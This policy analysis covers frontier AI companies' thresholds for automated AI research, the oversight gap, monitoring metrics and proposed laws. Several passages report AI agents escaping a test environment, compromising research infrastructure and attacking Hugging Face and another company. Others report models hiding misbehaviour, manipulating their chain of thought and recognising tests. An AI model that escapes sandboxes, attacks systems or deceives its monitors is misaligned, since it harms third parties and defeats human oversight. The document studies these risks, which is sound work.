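Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised to act if automated research reaches certain levels. Each threshold combines a capability or a speed of progress, a way to judge whether AI has reached it, and a promised response. For example, a company might promise to protect its models against theft by foreign spies once the models can do a junior researcher's job. It would also have to decide how well a model must do the job, and what evidence would show this. A threshold is of little use if the promised response is minor, or if the company can always argue that its models haven't reached it.

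### The thresholds now in force

The current thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's document is the oldest, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

| Threshold | What has to be true | Promised response |
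|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by substitution | Models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
| Anthropic, by acceleration | AI progress is twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects it to be, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research | The same |
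| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a generation of progress takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
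| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Security level 4, and the same safety case |

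All three companies include security on the list because anyone who stole such a model could use it to build stronger ones. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from a scale by the research organization RAND, whose higher levels protect against more capable attackers. The company recommends these levels for the whole field and thinks they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

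A safety case is a documented argument that a particular use of a model is safe enough. Google DeepMind counts automating AI research as a high-risk internal use, so it would need a safety case before letting a model do that research, but not to continue developing the model. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level, while Anthropic promises to delay it only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

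Some similar-looking criteria differ a good deal in practice. AI researchers that cost four times as much as human ones could meet Anthropic's substitution test but not Google DeepMind's. The required speeds differ too. OpenAI's example of Critical progress is a generation of models in four weeks, which implies that one took 20 weeks in 2024. A generation every five weeks would be four times as fast as in 2024 but wouldn't meet OpenAI's speed test. Google DeepMind doesn't give a number for "substantially".

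### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling

Anthropic has changed its threshold several times:

| Date | Version | The threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research work, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | A rewritten policy, in which AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
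| April 2026 | 3.1 | A clearer definition of the doubling |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, however much AI contributes to it |

Anthropic made the April change because readers could take the earlier wording to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. The current policy means twice the progress in capabilities, which is much harder to reach. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress at that rate in a single year would mean 81-fold growth. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

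The July change deals with the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI restored the old rate. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but a graph of capabilities would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

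Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the entry-level threshold, which would have given an earlier warning, probably at about the level of OpenAI's research intern. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding responses.

### What crossing it would require of Anthropic

The required responses to a model reaching a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred it from deploying a model past a threshold without the required safeguards.

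Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that has passed the threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which looks like the most probable situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

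Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. A lone pause might achieve little, but a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close protects the public much less than the original one did.

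Crossing the threshold would mainly bring more security work, monitoring and outside scrutiny. If Anthropic also redacted important parts of its risk report, it would have to show the full text to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company, withholding only what the law requires it to withhold. The reviewer would publish its view of the report's reasoning and the redactions.

### METR's objections to the February report

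Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In February 2026 it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Besides criticizing the weak staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A company that looks only for full automation could miss the doubling in the pace of progress described in its own policy.

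METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measurements that would give earlier warning.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to match the expected changes. That second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

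### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

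Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it estimated the factor at just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could be higher. Brinsa reports, however, that Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

In early November, Anthropic stated in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment of the company that week, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She interpreted the threshold as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's estimates of a roughly twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, seem to meet both conditions.

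The first condition is a close call. Anthropic's index gives a factor of 1.9, but the margin of error is wide and the baseline is uncertain. A slow period before late 2025 would make the later speedup look bigger than it is. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code by then, so the baseline may include some AI help. The policy specifies a baseline without significant help, which could be slower and give a higher factor.

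The policy also contains a second comparison, with the rate Anthropic would expect in the absence of significant contributions from AI. METR's estimates imply that this would now be about 1.2 times the old rate. That gives two different answers:

| Compared with | Present speed of progress |
|---|---|
| The earlier rate | About 1.9 times |
| The rate expected now without AI | About 1.6 times |

If AI's share is 80%, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate for both figures to be at least two. On this reading, Anthropic had probably not crossed the threshold by October. But the wording is ambiguous. The policy separately requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, and that condition would add very little if AI had to produce the whole doubling by itself. If "the rate we'd expect" means the old trend, Cotra's case is about as likely to be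 right as wrong.

Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes "or expects" a doubling, so a forecast could be enough. The phrase "may imminently meet" is close to such a forecast but not quite one. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, and METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck in the next year supports that expectation.

In Anthropic's public response, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, whose job includes interpreting the policy. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

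### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI has been more definite about its lower threshold, High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and placed GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day in November, below that level. OpenAI called Astra the first such model it had deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they mattered most.

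No company has announced reaching OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement or an equivalent. However, OpenAI has reached Critical in cybersecurity, where its framework contains the same promise to halt. Before it had finished its tests, OpenAI applied a cautious standard and announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the original Astra met the threshold and described the stronger safeguards the company would use when releasing it.

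That was consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also decides which safeguards are adequate, so reaching Critical for self-improvement could lead to a long pause, a short one, or none at all if the company has the safeguards ready.

### Warning before or after the fact

A capability test can give a company a warning before it uses a model widely. The company can give the model research tasks, compare it with human researchers and strengthen security before the model speeds up any research. But tests saturate, as Anthropic's did, and a model that passes all of them might still be poor at choosing a research direction.

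A test of speed avoids much of this guesswork because it measures the effect that worries the companies. But a company needs several models to tell a new trend from one lucky release, and progress continues while it waits. The warning from OpenAI's Critical test could come late because the faster pace must last "several months". If that means 12 weeks, a company moving five times as fast as in 2024 would make 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the test, or three generations of models at four weeks each.

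OpenAI tries to solve this by pairing the speed test with a leading indicator, the superhuman research scientist, but the indicator doesn't help because OpenAI hasn't defined it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that current models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and that the framework doesn't explain what else a model must do to count as "superhuman."

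Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly earlier than its main ones so that a model doesn't cross a main threshold between two assessments. It also counts its own research progress as evidence. Outsiders might get more out of a model for weapons or hacking than the company's testers do, but Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. Using its own progress as evidence is therefore sensible, though a company's records can show an acceleration only after it has begun.

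Combining a lower threshold based on capability with a higher one based on speed would probably work better than using either alone. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was close to this. The lower threshold would sometimes give a false alarm, which matters less if the response is easy to carry out, such as keeping better logs or having outsiders check the company's measurements.

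### Companies as their own judges

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. The outside assessment *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Government institutes and private testers examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

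Vague definitions make self-assessment harder to challenge. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. The definition of Critical covers exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, so OpenAI could argue that one serious attack wasn't enough.

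Anthropic's rule for outside review has a similar weakness. Review is required only after Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold and that its redactions hide important information. But an outside opinion is most useful when a company says it is just below the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

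The companies sometimes choose the inconvenient answer. OpenAI has given its own models High and Critical ratings, and Anthropic voluntarily let METR see evidence that made its public statement look too reassuring. The companies also have the best data, so letting an outsider decide would help only if the outsider had access to unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

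Until then, a company could at least state in advance how sure it has to be before it acts. If Anthropic had adopted the standard OpenAI used for cyberattacks and promised to act as soon as it could not rule out a doubling, its private estimate in August would have required it to act.

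## Oversight when AI does the research

A company can act on a threshold only if its staff know what its AI systems are doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reading an agent's code and rejecting it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Even with enough skilled reviewers, the gap remains if managers tell them to work on the next model instead.

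### Why the gap could grow

AI produces more work than people can review. Suppose a company's reviewers miss 20 serious bugs in its code each week. If AI lets engineers make eight times as many code changes and nothing else changes, reviewers will miss 160. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. At that rate, about 107 of the 160 bugs would remain. To bring the number back to 20, the automated reviewer would have to catch seven out of every eight.

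Faster research also leaves less time between models. If people need six weeks to study a new model and the next one arrives after 20 weeks, they have 14 weeks to act on what they find. If the next one arrives after four weeks, they are still studying the old one. Each decision to train another model matters more if the next jump in capability is larger.

Fewer people may understand each result. Researchers who stop writing code can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If companies also employ fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to build a dangerous system, with few colleagues able to object.

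Finally, models could pass flaws to their successors. A model that prepares the training data and writes the tests for the next model can introduce its faults into both. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Even a small risk adds up. If each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is about 40%.

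### Can AI do the overseeing?

AI also makes some oversight easier. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would be unlikely to accept. Agents can also do routine work, which gives people more time for review. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, though it says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace.

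Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. Kahn calls this circular, since the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is only partly circular, because a company could use a new model to fix security holes before attackers find them. But the company has to trust the new model first, which requires oversight of the model.

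AI would have to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research to keep the gap from growing. This may be difficult because safety is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehaviour better can look like one that misbehaves less. The Claude agents that did well at supervising a stronger model had the advantage of a clear score to improve.

The AI reviewer's mistakes would also have to differ from the author's. If two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of flaws get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and tends to miss the same flaws, close to 10% get past both.

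People also need a way to check the AI reviewers. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI often has to supervise those messages in training, which creates an incentive for models to make their reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning out. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

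### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress and the oversight gap. Companies would hold most of the data:

| Metric | What it measures | Who would hold the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | AI's scores on research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Real research is less tidy, and models may have seen the answers |
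| 2. Comparison trials | How AI, people and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Whoever runs the trial | The result depends on how skilled the people are |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | The AI might behave differently without the instruction |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies and outside testers | Models may recognize the test and behave well |
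| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Companies, with some outside estimates | It doesn't show why efficiency improved |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps them | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Companies | Staff may play down AI's part |
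| 8. Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, including review | Companies | Tracking software can't see how carefully someone reads |
| 9. Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI's work that proves defective, by level of review | Companies | Nobody counts the defects that everyone missed |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies | Models that hide well lower the count |
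| 11. Headcount | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Companies, with some public data | Companies may keep hiring until AI can do the last human task |
| 12. Compute use | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Customer demand also changes the split |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Companies | Dearer chips raise it without any automation |
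| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Staff may approve everything without looking |

Oversight retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap itself, but weaker oversight can make their results look better. Suppose AI's code contains 100 defects a month and the company eventually finds 80. If its checks get worse and find only 40, the recorded defect rate halves. Red-teaming helps distinguish this from a real improvement because the testers know how many faults they planted.

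For this reason Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be harmless if the AI is reliable, but it would be worrying if defects were rising too.

Many of the metrics also change only after automation has happened, and the last steps of automation may barely change them. If AI goes from doing 95% of the work to doing 99%, the recorded share rises by only four points, but the maximum possible speedup under Amdahl's law rises from 20-fold to 100-fold.

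### OpenAI's training pause

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. Agents had also broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and the September report describe what followed:

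| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The service used for training | Shut it down, then restored it with more restrictions |
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet | Stopped them, then decided case by case which could resume |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still had it on hold on 18 August |
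| Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | Continued them |

Some work with the new Astra models continued during the pause. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on these models went to runs that tested the new safeguards.

On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking and restricted it to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of work, and the total fell by only about 2%.

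Whether the restrictions worked depends on their purpose. If the danger came from Astra in particular, moving the chips to weaker models reduced it. But restricting one class of models did little to slow AI research in general. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where the restricted compute goes.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored its internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run in which a model used tools. The new system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

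Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work it covers, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to give up about a sixth of that work. Outside testers have found gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal agents, so monitoring well may take more compute than that.

### Public tracking

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. To enforce this, a regulator would need access to the underlying records and common definitions of, for example, a successful task or a high-stakes decision. Otherwise each company could report the measures that make it look best. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but a description is much easier to provide than comparable numbers.

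Commercial secrecy is the main objection. Companies don't want rivals to know how they divide their compute, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But a total can hide a large change at one company. If one of five companies doubles its pace and the other four don't change, the average speedup is only 1.2 times.

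A regulator would also need enough staff to use the data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one blueprint for federal rules, warns that a requirement to assess models before release would be only as strong as the government agency responsible for it. An assessment at release may come too late for automated research, because a company can use a new model for research months before releasing it.

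### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, so that it can be slowed if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause.

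In June, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on AI's effects on society, set out the conditions for a useful pause in *When AI builds itself*. Several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did so.

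Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many ordinary uses. Governments could track the chips and limit the size of training runs, but better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit in two years would match one that uses nine times as much compute today. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor research on algorithms, which can use much smaller experiments.

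*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports suspicion about Anthropic's motives. The warning could help attract investors before the company's planned share sale, and Anthropic had recently weakened its own commitment to pause. These are reasons to doubt that Anthropic would pause when it needed to, but they don't affect its argument that a pause needs verification.

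In September, Pachocki went further than the July statement, writing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Enforcing them would require a measure of how well a company can detect misbehaviour. Red-teaming could provide one, but a model's score on planted faults may be a poor guide to faults that nobody thought to plant.

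In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He wants to slow it instead, and proposes a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Speed limits require an agreed way to measure speed. METR's methods put Anthropic's recent acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a company complied with a limit of two could depend on the method used.

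He also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. These evaluators could see data that outsiders can't, but they would still need a rule for choosing between the methods.

Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched this position. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers was leaked. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise it.

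*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is a reply to the many critics who object that such limits would let China win. The argument is plausible while China is behind, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that has caught up. A long pause could also force safety researchers to test their ideas on outdated models.

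### Bills in Congress and California

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, is the most sweeping of these bills. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the ban. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The agency would have to decide how many tasks are enough and which people to compare the AI with. It would also have to measure what a model could do after changes nobody has made yet.

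Casar has also called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to temporarily ban recursive self-improvement.

Any such ban must define how much AI help is too much. Banning all AI contributions to building a better model would outlaw the way the leading companies already work, while banning only fully autonomous development would let a company comply by having one person approve every step. Inspectors would need logs of who proposed, wrote and approved each change, and they would have to judge whether the approver had really reviewed it. The approval rate wouldn't settle this, because a manager who approved all 1,000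 of an agent's proposals may have an excellent agent or may not be reading the proposals.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. This raises the same question as Amodei's speed limit, and it would also give a company near its limit a reason to make its models look weak. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could run secret tests on unreleased models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time if they keep doubling every 3.6 months.

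A California bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, would limit what goes into research instead of what comes out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, who advised one of its sponsors and support it, describe two main rules. Both apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development and have trained at least one very large model:

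- The company may use only a certain percentage of its compute for that research, including training, experiments and running agents.
- For a certain period after it last changes a new model, it may not use the model to automate that research. It may still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also supports the bill but expects some very good objections to its main provisions.

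The waiting period would weaken the feedback loop. If a company produced a new model every four weeks and had to wait 12 weeks before using it for research, the models doing its research would always be about three generations old. Inspectors would have to know which model did each piece of work, and whether a project that the company called safety research also made its models more capable.

The compute limit is easier to check, since companies already track chip use to plan and control costs. It also covers all of a company's models together, so moving chips from one model to another, as OpenAI did in August, wouldn't get around it. But the limit is a percentage, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research and still comply.
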